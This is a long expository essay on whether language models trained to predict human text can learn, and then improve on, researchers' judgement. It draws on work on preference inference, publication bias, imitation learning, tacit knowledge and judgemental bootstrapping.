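In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose someone picks two primes, multiplies them, and writes down the product followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. Yudkowsky concludes that the intelligence of the people who wrote the training text doesn't limit how hard it is to predict. He adds that it would be surprising if models solved such a different task by thinking the way humans do.

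Andreas, janus and Yudkowsky could all be right, but their views have different implications for judgement. Andreas would expect the model to represent something like the author's aims. Janus's view allows one model to contain many judges, none of which represents the model's own judgement. On Yudkowsky's view, a model might predict a good judge's decisions by a method unlike judging. That would leave open whether the model could do better than the judge.

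The prime number example also shows a weakness in the argument. If the primes are large enough, a network that can't factor their product will spread its probability over many plausible digits and incur a higher loss. Training rewards the model for working backwards from text to cause, but it can't guarantee success. Research papers may often be just as hard to work backwards from, because researchers start with an aim and reject many ideas along the way, while the model is trained only on the finished paper.

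### Ten bits in sixteen thousand

Even when a model could infer an author's judgement, training may do little to reward it. Suppose a paper has 8,000 tokens and a good model's loss averages 2 bits per token, where one bit is the loss from giving the right token a probability of 0.5. The loss for the whole paper is 16,000 bits. If its authors picked their topic from 1,000 equally likely candidates, predicting that choice accounts for $\log_2 1000$, or about 10, of those bits.

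A model that perfectly captured why they chose this topic would therefore save at most 10 bits, less than 0.1 per cent of the total, whereas a 1 per cent improvement on everything else, such as grammar, terminology and the usual order of sections, would save 160. The topic also appears in the title, so after the first line the model can read it there. These figures are only illustrative, but realistic ones would probably be just as lopsided.

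The choice of topic is a small part of the judgement in a paper. The authors also decide which result goes in the abstract, which check deserves a figure and which doubt gets only half a sentence. In the example of the checkers and extenders, using the clue saved about a tenth of a bit on one choice. If a paper contains 300 such choices, it would save about 30 bits, three times the number needed to encode the topic. What the authors abandoned would reveal even more, but finished papers seldom mention it.

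Thirty bits is still only 0.2 per cent of the total, but the Amazon experiment suggests that this could be enough. A reviewer's overall opinion is only about one bit of information, and the network learned it anyway because it helped to predict so many later words. An author's aims probably help in the same way, though more weakly, since the word "terrible" reveals an opinion much faster than the order of two experiments reveals an aim. As models improve, things like judgement should also make up a larger share of the remaining loss, because a model that has learned grammar and section order can improve little on them.

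This objection gives a reason to expect models to learn judgement late and incompletely. It doesn't show that they can't learn it.

### Did Alice want to win?

A second objection would apply even to a model that predicted people perfectly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates it with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls.

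Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win a big pot, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has them. These aims are opposites, but either one leads her to call when combined with the right belief about Bob's cards.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is a general problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which gives the person's goals, and a planner $p$, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes and turns the goals into behaviour $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any goals, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from those goals.

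Suppose the research group picks candidate seven, the check on last year's result. An observer could say that its members want the truth and plan fairly well. But they might also want nothing at all and act from fixed habit, or want nothing except to do exactly what they do at each moment. There is also a mirror image of the sensible account. Define the reversed planner $-p$ as the one that treats every goal as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

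$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

In this account, the group's members want to stay ignorant and are so consistently bad at it that they keep discovering things.

Watching the group for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also cite a theorem implying that, without further assumptions, anything a machine does on the person's behalf could turn out at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done.

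Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't single out the sensible account here, though it is the usual reason to reject silly accounts and a natural reason to prefer "green" to "grue". They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an account. The habit account is about as short as any account can be, because it contains little beyond the behaviour itself. The mirror image is about as short as the sensible account, since it only adds two minus signs. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible account is longer than silly accounts such as the habit one, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. Even if that conjecture is wrong, simplicity gives little reason to prefer the sensible account to its mirror image.

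The group's next choice is still just as easy to predict, because all the accounts give the same prediction. The difference between them matters when someone wants the model to improve on the group's choices. If the group picks candidate four, a model meant to do better has to distinguish a lapse from a real preference for quick publications. This is a serious gap in the argument for predictors, because even a perfect model of what people do doesn't separate their aims from their errors.

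To close the gap, Armstrong and Mindermann say, a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One common assumption is that people choose better options more often, with probabilities

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta V(a)}$$

where $V(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how reliably they choose well. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use in preference tuning. It rules out the mirror image straight away, because someone who kept choosing the worse option would need a negative $\beta$. But it treats mistakes as random, when many human mistakes are systematic. A researcher who always underestimates how long experiments take would seem to enjoy missing deadlines.

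For a model trained on text, a more promising assumption is that people are mostly sincere, and roughly right, when they describe their goals and regrets. Human writing is full of sentences such as "in hindsight, we should have checked this first". These sentences are themselves behaviour, so a sufficiently perverse account can explain them too. Still, people routinely make this assumption about one another. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, and infer that they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A model can copy what people say about each other's motives without deriving those motives itself, but its developers still have to decide whether to trust what it copies.

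### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a direct attempt to train a predictor on human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict those choices. They computed the loss only on what participants did, not on the instructions.

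For people who were not in its training data, Centaur had an average loss of 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks had a loss of 0.56, and Centaur's predictions were better than theirs in all but one experiment. The training data included a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and Centaur also predicted people's choices well in a version about magic carpets. The training data included no logical reasoning, but fine-tuning still reduced the loss there from 1.92 to 1.65.

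Critics asked what Centaur had learned. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed everything except the choices from the transcripts of four tasks. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the tasks. But it did best with the original instructions, so it was making some use of them.

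Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play by itself, so that its choices replaced the human ones in the text. In one game, a player chooses between a slot machine that pays out 80 per cent of the time and one that pays out 20 per cent of the time. After 50 turns, the payout rates swap. People notice within several turns and switch machines. A crude rule that predicts each choice will be the same as the last is almost always right, because it misses only the moment when people switch. But if the rule's predictions replace the human choices, it stays with the wrong machine after the swap.

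Centaur had some of the same weakness. It predicted choices in this game better than plain Llama did, although those choices came from a standard learning model, not from people. But it adapted less well when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. People explore more when they have more turns left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't do this in a second game. Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of game and reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way, so the two teams disagree about how human its play is.

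The most worrying criticism for anyone who hopes to get research taste from prediction is that a good average score can hide failures in the cases where judgement matters most. Most papers extend earlier work, so a model that always predicted another extension would score well, but it would miss the rare occasions when somebody goes back and checks that work.

A much smaller model than Centaur can also achieve a low loss on familiar experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion adjustable numbers can match a reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants in familiar experiments. The larger models do better on unfamiliar experiments. This makes Centaur's results on magic carpets and logic better evidence than its overall score that it learned something general about how people choose. Even in those experiments,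 the experimenters usually told participants what to aim for, so we can learn little from the results about how people decide what is worth aiming for.

### Listeners who like everything

Musical taste has no right answers, so predicting it is closer to a test of whether models know what people value. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey. They gave a model each person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and whether they lived in a city, then asked it to say, as that person, which of 17 kinds of music it liked. They used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to produce 60 simulated versions of each respondent, or 554,940 in all.

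Real respondents liked 24 per cent of the genres on average, while simulated respondents liked 40 to 46 per cent, depending on the model. About 19 per cent of real respondents liked folk music, compared with 82 per cent of those simulated by GPT-4.1.

The simulated people's tastes in different genres were also related in the wrong way. For each pair of genres, the team measured how strongly liking one was related to liking or disliking the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average strength was similar, at 0.26 for real people and 0.25 for simulated ones, but across the 136 pairs the real and simulated values had a correlation of only 0.06. The strength for blues and classic rock was 0.40 among real people and 0.04 among simulated ones, while for hip-hop and bluegrass it was 0.07 among real people and 0.61 among simulated ones.

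Many of the errors look like stereotypes. Among real respondents, income was almost unrelated to liking classical music, but richer simulated people liked it noticeably more. Women are somewhat more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, and the models made that difference several times larger. Women also like country music more than men do, but that difference almost disappeared in the simulations.

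Ma and colleagues say their design can't establish the cause, but they offer some conjectures. One is that developers train assistants to be agreeable, which could make them say yes too often. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which compares models with choices from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments, gives this some support. Another is that people write a lot about what music means and much less about what they listen to. A model can learn from such text that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, without learning who really likes them.

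The second conjecture suggests a risk in training a model of research taste on papers. Researchers write a lot about why their work is important, novel and timely, so the model could learn how they justify their choices and still be quite bad at predicting how they make those choices. Centaur may have done better partly because it learned from people's actual choices, although slot machines and music are too different for a fair comparison.

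The models in the taste study date from early 2025, and the team didn't fine-tune them on any survey answers. More recent models do contain useful information about what groups of people think. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses the accuracy of a model's estimate as the number of real people whose answers would be equally informative. The best model was worth 28 people on survey questions that appeared in only one report, and 75 on questions that pollsters had asked repeatedly.

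## What finished work leaves out

Researchers explain at length why their projects matter, but mostly when the projects worked. They seldom publish failures or list the options they turned down. They also leave out some of what guides their decisions, and they couldn't put all of it into words. Papers therefore give a model only part of what went into a decision. The usual proposal is to give the model a fuller record of the work, and several teams have now tried this.

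### A hundred bold projects and a hundred safe ones

Suppose the researchers in a field try 100 bold projects, of which 10 succeed, and 100 safe ones, of which 40 succeed. They publish every success but only a tenth of the failures.

| | Successes | Failures | Failures in print | Success rate in print | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 90 | 9 | 10 of 19, or 53% | 10% |
| Safe | 40 | 60 | 6 | 40 of 46, or 87% | 40% |

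Suppose also that a bold success is worth three safe ones. Someone who relies on the published record will value a bold project at 0.53 × 3, or about 1.6, and a safe one at 0.87, and will choose the bold one. But the bold project is actually worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average, and the safe one 0.4.

Reading more papers doesn't help, because the next thousand will have the same proportions. What would help is knowing the fraction $q$ of failures that researchers publish. If a project succeeds with probability $p$, then

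$$\text{odds of success in print} = \frac{1}{q} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For bold projects, the odds in print are 10 to 9. Multiplying by a tenth gives 1 to 9, the real success rate of 10 per cent. But readers can't learn $q$ from the papers, and the published record can mislead them even when $q$ is fairly high. In this example, bold projects look better in print than safe ones unless researchers publish more than four ninths of their failures. The correction is harder still if $q$ differs between bold and safe projects, as it might if a bold failure makes a better story.

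A language model is trained on blog posts, memoirs and complaints about journals as well as papers, so it can learn that failures go unpublished. It can then infer which way to correct the published rates, but not by how much.

Projects that nobody tried leave even less behind. The research group with ten candidate experiments ran one, and the other nine have no results, so even a complete archive of its experiments couldn't show whether it chose well. Journals' decisions record some rejections, and researchers have fine-tuned models on them, but the rejected papers also report finished work.

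### Reactions that didn't work

Chemists have run some of the clearest tests, since they have large databases of published reactions and can check fairly easily whether a reaction worked. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a team that collected between 37,000 and 190,000 published reactions for each of four reaction types and couldn't train a useful predictor for any of them. Average errors were 15 per cent or more, compared with roughly 5 per cent for models trained on systematically varied experiments. Part of the problem was missing failures. Another part was that chemists repeat what works, so a large database can contain rather little information. For one reaction type, almost 45,000 of the 75,600 records used the same reagent, and reproducing that imbalance in the training data raised the error by about 30 per cent.

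Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues at IBM Research trained a model directly on failed reactions (*Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, 2025). They started with a language model trained on US patents to predict the product of a reaction. Ordinary fine-tuning is little use for failed reactions, because it would teach the model to predict the wrong product, so they trained a classifier to distinguish successes from failures and used it to score the model's predictions in reinforcement learning.

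Trained on 22 successes and 748 failures, this method predicted 58.6 per cent of the test reactions correctly. Fine-tuning on the 22 successes alone gave 54.9 per cent, which the team counted as no improvement. But with 220 successes, plain fine-tuning reached 68.5 per cent, while the method that used failures reached 63.2 per cent. Failures helped when successes were scarce, but having ten times as many successes helped more. The failures in this test were artificial. On data from real screening experiments, the method's advantage over fine-tuning was between 1.4 and 3.4 percentage points.

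Artificial failures also helped in *FREA* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether a reaction is feasible. A model improved when it learned to rank real reactions above invented alternatives, and the same amount of extra training on real reactions alone didn't reproduce the gain. The result comes from a single training run.

It would be convenient if developers could invent failed research projects in the same way. I doubt—

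perhaps wrongly—that they can, because anyone inventing a realistic failure would already have to know which projects fail. The alternative is to keep the real ones. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* recommends electronic lab notebooks, which store failed reactions in a form that a model can use.

### Logs of past experiments

Experiments in AI research come closer to the group's choice among ten candidates. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested models without giving them past records. They cite a study that did provide records, *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, for which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments that had used 171,862 hours of processor time. The experiments came from nine settings, most of which involved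 training small language models. Each record describes a system, a change to it, and how much the change raised or lowered its score.

The team put such records into the prompt of Claude Opus 5, without training it further, and asked it to predict the effects of changes it hadn't seen. They measured the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the model puts the changes in the right order and around 0 when it orders them at random. Records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five settings, giving the model records from the other four when it made predictions for each one raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

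The records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models scored 0.64 with records, while the best scored 0.62 without them. Longer reasoning raised Claude's score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest reasoning effort raised it to 0.89. Better predictions also led to better choices. When the model had to pick three of 16 candidates, records from the same setting cut the average loss from missing the best one by 58 per cent.

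Old records can mislead when applied mechanically. A simple method that looks up the most similar past changes predicted that a variant of the training algorithm Muon would improve a system called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude predicted the size of the drop almost exactly, even without records.

The study is good evidence that logs improve appraisal. It is weaker evidence about failures in particular, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare full records with records of successes alone. They also counted a change as good if it raised a benchmark score, so the model had to judge what would work after somebody else had decided what was worth improving.

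Hanchun Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested records of failures and successes separately, on a very small scale. AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, ran simulations of waves and currents and produced 58 records, 43 of them about failures. Other agents then attempted three new problems. They solved none without records, one with the records of successes, and all three with the records of failures. A method that works on one equation often fails on a related one, and the agents could see where from the failure records. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a larger test on clinical trials, and predicts that records of successes alone will make predictions worse than no records at all. In Wang's test, agents did better with records of successes than with no records, but three problems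 are too few to settle the question.

Records of failure can also hold an agent back. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, gave one agent a paper-style account of an existing solution and another agent a package that also included earlier agents' dead ends. The agent with the dead ends made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. In one case it settled on a good idea after 9 minutes, while the other agent took 395 minutes to reach it. But it finished ahead on only three tasks. On the other two, the agent with the ordinary account overtook it using ideas that the records didn't mention. A list of past attempts seems to keep an agent's attention on similar ideas, which is a drawback if the aim is to find a new problem.

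Journals of negative results struggled because writing up a failure was extra work that nobody rewarded. When agents do the experiments, a log exists without that extra work. *Symposium* (2026) proposes that agents share everything they do, including dead ends and inconclusive results, and calls this material the "lore of the laboratory".

### The brake light

Even a complete log of experiments might not show why somebody chose to run them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by predicting what a human driver does. Its camera images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the human driver very well, but it is useless when the network drives, because the light only comes on once somebody has braked. If the developers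 cover the dashboard, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

The problem also appears in less contrived cases. de Haan and colleagues cite another team's results from a driving simulator, where giving a network information about the car's recent path made it better at predicting human drivers but much worse at driving. It covered about half the distance it did without that information and had nearly twice as many collisions.

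The brake light is an incidental cue that accompanies the real reason for braking. Papers contain many such cues, including the claims of importance and timeliness that authors usually add after choosing a question.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) considers what happens when the record omits the real reason altogether. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model that learns from this record correctly predicts that the box the expert opens will contain the prize.

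Now the model has to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, it will be certain of finding the prize. With $\theta$ for the prize's location and $a$ for the chosen box, the correct calculation is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}$$

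where $do(a)$ means that the model made the choice itself, so the choice is no evidence about $\theta$.

The same mistake could affect candidate seven, the check on last year's result. Suppose that 5 per cent of published results contain a serious error, but that researchers who recheck a result find one 80 per cent of the time, because they only recheck results that look wrong. A model that has learned that good researchers recheck old results, but not when they do so, might pick a result at random and expect an 80 per cent chance of finding a serious error, when the chance that it contains one is only 5 per cent.

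Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem, because they all lack the same information. Their remedy needs an expert to show, during training, what to do in situations the model's own actions have led to. They left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. They add that the error is small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, as a detailed lab notebook might.

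### Too cautious as well as too bold

Missing information about the author can distort a model's choices in another way. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. A player who starts with a diamond wins only by choosing diamonds in both later rounds. Anyone who knows the rules should choose three diamonds and win every time.

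Suppose a model learns from people who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so among the winners the share who started with a heart is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{4}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If a user asks the model to play like a winner, it will start with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would finish the diamond sequence correctly. Ambitious research often resembles the diamonds because it succeeds only if someone makes several good decisions in a row. A model that learned from average researchers could underrate such projects because average researchers handle them badly. Unpublished failures have the opposite effect, making ambitious projects look too good, so it is hard to say in general whether a model trained on papers will overrate or underrate these projects.

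Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions can remove this error and the one in the prize-or-frog problem, and show improvements in simple games. Other researchers have worked out what a model can learn from recordings. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an exact test for whether imitation can succeed when the learner and the expert see different things. The test relies on assumptions about what causes what. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes facts that only the expert could see from disturbances that nobody could see. An imitator can sometimes infer the expert's private information from what happened earlier.

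Whether an imitator learns to work out hidden information from the history of a task depends on its training. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy and Choudhury (2022) found that imitators that could practise did learn this. Those that only had recordings tended to repeat their own past actions, and on several tasks they did worse with the history than without it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a remedy that needs no practice, but its designers had to know in advance which cue was misleading.

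There is still no general solution except to keep asking an expert, which takes a lot of the expert's time. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a robotics paper from November 2026, each version of the problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another version. An assistant that helps with research can at least ask its user whether anything in the logs looked odd.

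### Meno's paradox

Asking an expert only works if the expert can answer. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno wonders how anyone can search for something they don't know, since they won't recognise it when they find it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, responds to this puzzle in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He argues that since scientists do find good problems, they must have some knowledge of what they are looking for before they can state it, which he calls tacit knowledge. His example is the followers of Copernicus, who insisted for 140 years before Newton that the earth really went round the sun, and that this was more than a convenient way to calculate the planets' positions. Polanyi thinks they sensed that the theory had consequences nobody had yet discovered.

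If Polanyi is right, papers may leave out the knowledge behind a good choice of problem because their authors couldn't have written it down. But people's behaviour can reveal a skill they can't describe. Polanyi describes an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants began to react to those syllables as if they expected a shock. They couldn't say which syllables they were, but the psychologists could tell from their reactions. Polanyi's best-known example is that people recognise faces without being able to explain how, and computers have since learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs.

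The photographs were enough because they showed the features that people respond to. For candidate seven, the equivalent would be the logs that one member of the group looked at twice and a record of where she stopped to look. Papers rarely include either, so Polanyi's argument is a good reason to doubt that papers are enough, but a weaker reason to doubt that any record could be.

A predictive model has a crude counterpart to her second look, since its loss is high on a log entry that differs from its prediction. But its loss is also high on a random serial number, which isn't worth investigating. Knowing which oddities matter is much closer to what Polanyi had in mind.

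His example also has the same weakness as the published record of bold projects. People remember the Copernicans because they turned out to be right. Followers of many failed theories were probably just as sure that they had sensed something important. Without counting them, we can't tell how much of the Copernicans' confidence was foreknowledge and how much was luck.

Much of what researchers call tacit knowledge has just not been written down. Liu and colleagues examined 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine learning papers, and found that the papers fully specified only 45 per cent of them. About a quarter of the gaps were missing settings, which the authors could easily have included. Giving agents a fuller package of details raised their success at reproducing results from 57.4 to 64.4 per cent. However, the comparison favoured the package, because some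 of its contents came from the experts' own lists.

Liu and colleagues also suggest recording each time a researcher rejects, revises or approves something, since these decisions show what the researcher considers good work. The record would capture judgement in use, including judgement the researcher couldn't explain. But in their experiments, agents only read records of past work without training on them, and somebody had already chosen the goal of every task.

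## How a model of a judge can outperform the judge

A model that learns only from a person's decisions can make better decisions than that person. Psychologists showed this around 1970 with models simple enough to calculate by hand. People apply their own standards inconsistently, and a model can learn the standards without much of the inconsistency. Networks that learn to predict chess moves have since done something similar. This method only removes mistakes that vary between decisions or between people, so the model still learns any mistake that everybody makes.

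### Twenty-nine clinicians and their formulas

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw 11 scores from each patient's personality questionnaire and rated the patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic (out of touch with reality) or clearly neurotic (disturbed but still in touch with it).

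Goldberg built a model of each clinician by choosing 11 weights, one for each score, so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to that clinician's own ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to choose the weights. He then compared the clinicians' ratings and the models' ratings with the diagnoses, using correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The typical clinician scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31.

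That is a small difference, but 86 per cent of the formulas beat the clinician they came from. When Goldberg built the formulas from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79 per cent still won. Psychologists call this method judgemental bootstrapping. (It has nothing to do with the statistical technique of the same name.)

A clinician's rating consists of the part that the formula reproduces and everything else. The rest may include real insight, such as noticing a telling combination of scores, but it also includes boredom, tiredness and bad days. In Goldberg's analysis, which leaves these two parts separate,

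$$r_{\text{clinician}} = r_{\text{formula}} \times R + I$$

where $R$ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the formula's, and $I$ is the contribution of any insight that the formula misses. For the typical clinician, $R$ was 0.77, so the first term was 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24. Insight added a little under 0.05, for a total of 0.28. The formula had none of that insight and still came out ahead, because inconsistency cost the clinicians more than their insight gained them.

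### Random weights on an admissions committee

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tried the same thing in 1971 on the committee that admitted graduate students to his department. He compared the committee's opinions of applicants with the ratings faculty gave them in 1969, after they had spent some time in the programme, as he later described in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The committee's opinions had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, though Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. A model of the committee, based on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college, had a correlation of 0.25 with them.

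Dawes at first explained this much as Goldberg had, saying that the committee followed sound principles badly and the model extracted those principles. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he wrote "I was wrong". He had asked an assistant to replace the weights in such models with random ones, keeping only their direction, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. The assistant made 10,000 random models for each of five tasks. Dawes also tried giving every variable the same weight.

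| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses under a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

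On average, random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, except on the ellipses, and equal weights outperformed both every time. So the judges' subtler expertise probably contributed little to the success of their models. The models did well because they used sensible variables, counted each in the right direction and applied the same weights to every case.

Hiring records support the same conclusion. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, studied psychologists who had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities and then combined those ratings into an overall verdict. One random set of weights for the seven ratings, used for every candidate, reliably predicted job performance better than the verdicts did. In two of the three sets of records, the psychologists' accuracy was within the range that Yu and Kuncel got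 by drawing new random weights for each candidate.

A formula can outperform experts and still depend on them to choose its variables. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe the disease was. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' recorded observations did predict survival. The doctors knew what to look for but were bad at combining what they found. A language model that reads a research proposal isn't given a list of observations like theirs, so it has to work out what to look for and make the observations before it can combine them.

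### Five decades of comparisons

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) Human judges' answers had an average correlation of 0.55 with the right answers, compared with 0.64 for formulas that imitated the judges. The 0.64 is probably somewhat too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from the same cases used to fit the formulas, and they note that only new cases can really test such a model.

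The formulas had a smaller advantage over judges who were more experienced, or who had to work out the relevant facts themselves instead of reading them off a sheet. Both conditions are normal in research, so a formula may improve an experienced scientist's choice of experiment by less than the average gain.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a later review of 35 studies of realistic tasks, also finds that the models beat the judges overall. But the results vary a lot between studies, and in some the judges did better. Clinicians who estimated people's intelligence from inkblot tests had correlations 0.14 to 0.17 higher than their models, and managers who predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed had a correlation 0.08 higher.

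One apparent exception depended on how the researcher measured the inputs. Dawes describes an experiment in which bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 74 per cent right and the models of them 72 per cent. Some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after Goldberg rescaled them, 72 per cent of the models beat the officers they modelled. As with the three choices between experiments and the two units of measurement, the change of scale altered the models' answers but not the officers' decisions.

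### Five judges who are right 70 per cent of the time

Averaging several judges' ratings also removes inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings, the result scored 0.35, better than the typical formula. Modelling this average lowered the score slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula had little left to remove, and it still lost the insight.

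A simpler case shows how far this can go. Suppose that five judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.837$$

Five mediocre judges therefore make one fairly good judge. With 25 of them, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

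Now suppose that all five judges get the same 20 per cent of questions wrong, and that each is right 87.5 per cent of the time on the rest, with independent errors. Each judge is still right 0.8 × 0.875 = 70 per cent of the time, so testing them one by one would not reveal the difference. But the majority is now wrong on all of the shared 20 per cent and right on 98.4 per cent of the rest, which gives an overall score of 0.8 × 0.984, or 78.7 per cent. Adding more judges can bring the score closer to 80 per cent but never past it.

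Goldberg's clinicians seem to have had a problem of this second kind. The formula for their average rating scored 0.33, but one fitted to the actual diagnoses, using the same 11 scores, reached 0.46. Averaging 29 people should have cancelled most of their personal quirks, so much of the gap probably came from shared errors in weighting the scores. Goldberg quotes a warning from a 1965 book by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model of judges will reproduce any misconceptions they share about the evidence.

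### Turning down the temperature

A language model can take something like a majority vote among the people who wrote its training data. The software that picks each token from the model's probabilities has a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, which controls how strongly it favours the likelier tokens. In its usual form, it changes the probability $p_i$ of each option to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

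At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As the temperature approaches 0, the software almost always picks the likeliest option.

Suppose that 40 per cent of chess players find the best move in some position. In one case the others scatter evenly over four different mistakes, with 15 per cent making each. In another, 50 per cent of players make the same tempting mistake and 10 per cent make a different one. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly would play the best move this often:

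| Temperature | Mistakes scattered | One common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 10% |

In the first case, the model plays far better than the typical player even though most players get the position wrong, because the best move only has to be more popular than any single mistake. In the second case, a low temperature makes the model worse than the people it learned from.

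Lowering the temperature is equivalent to making the person more reliable in the random-error model of human choice, where a person chooses an option of value $V$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta V}$ and $\beta$ is their reliability. Raising that to the power $1/\tau$ gives $e^{(\beta/\tau)V}$, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. If people's mistakes are random in this way, the model behaves like a more careful version of them, but it makes any systematic mistakes more consistently.

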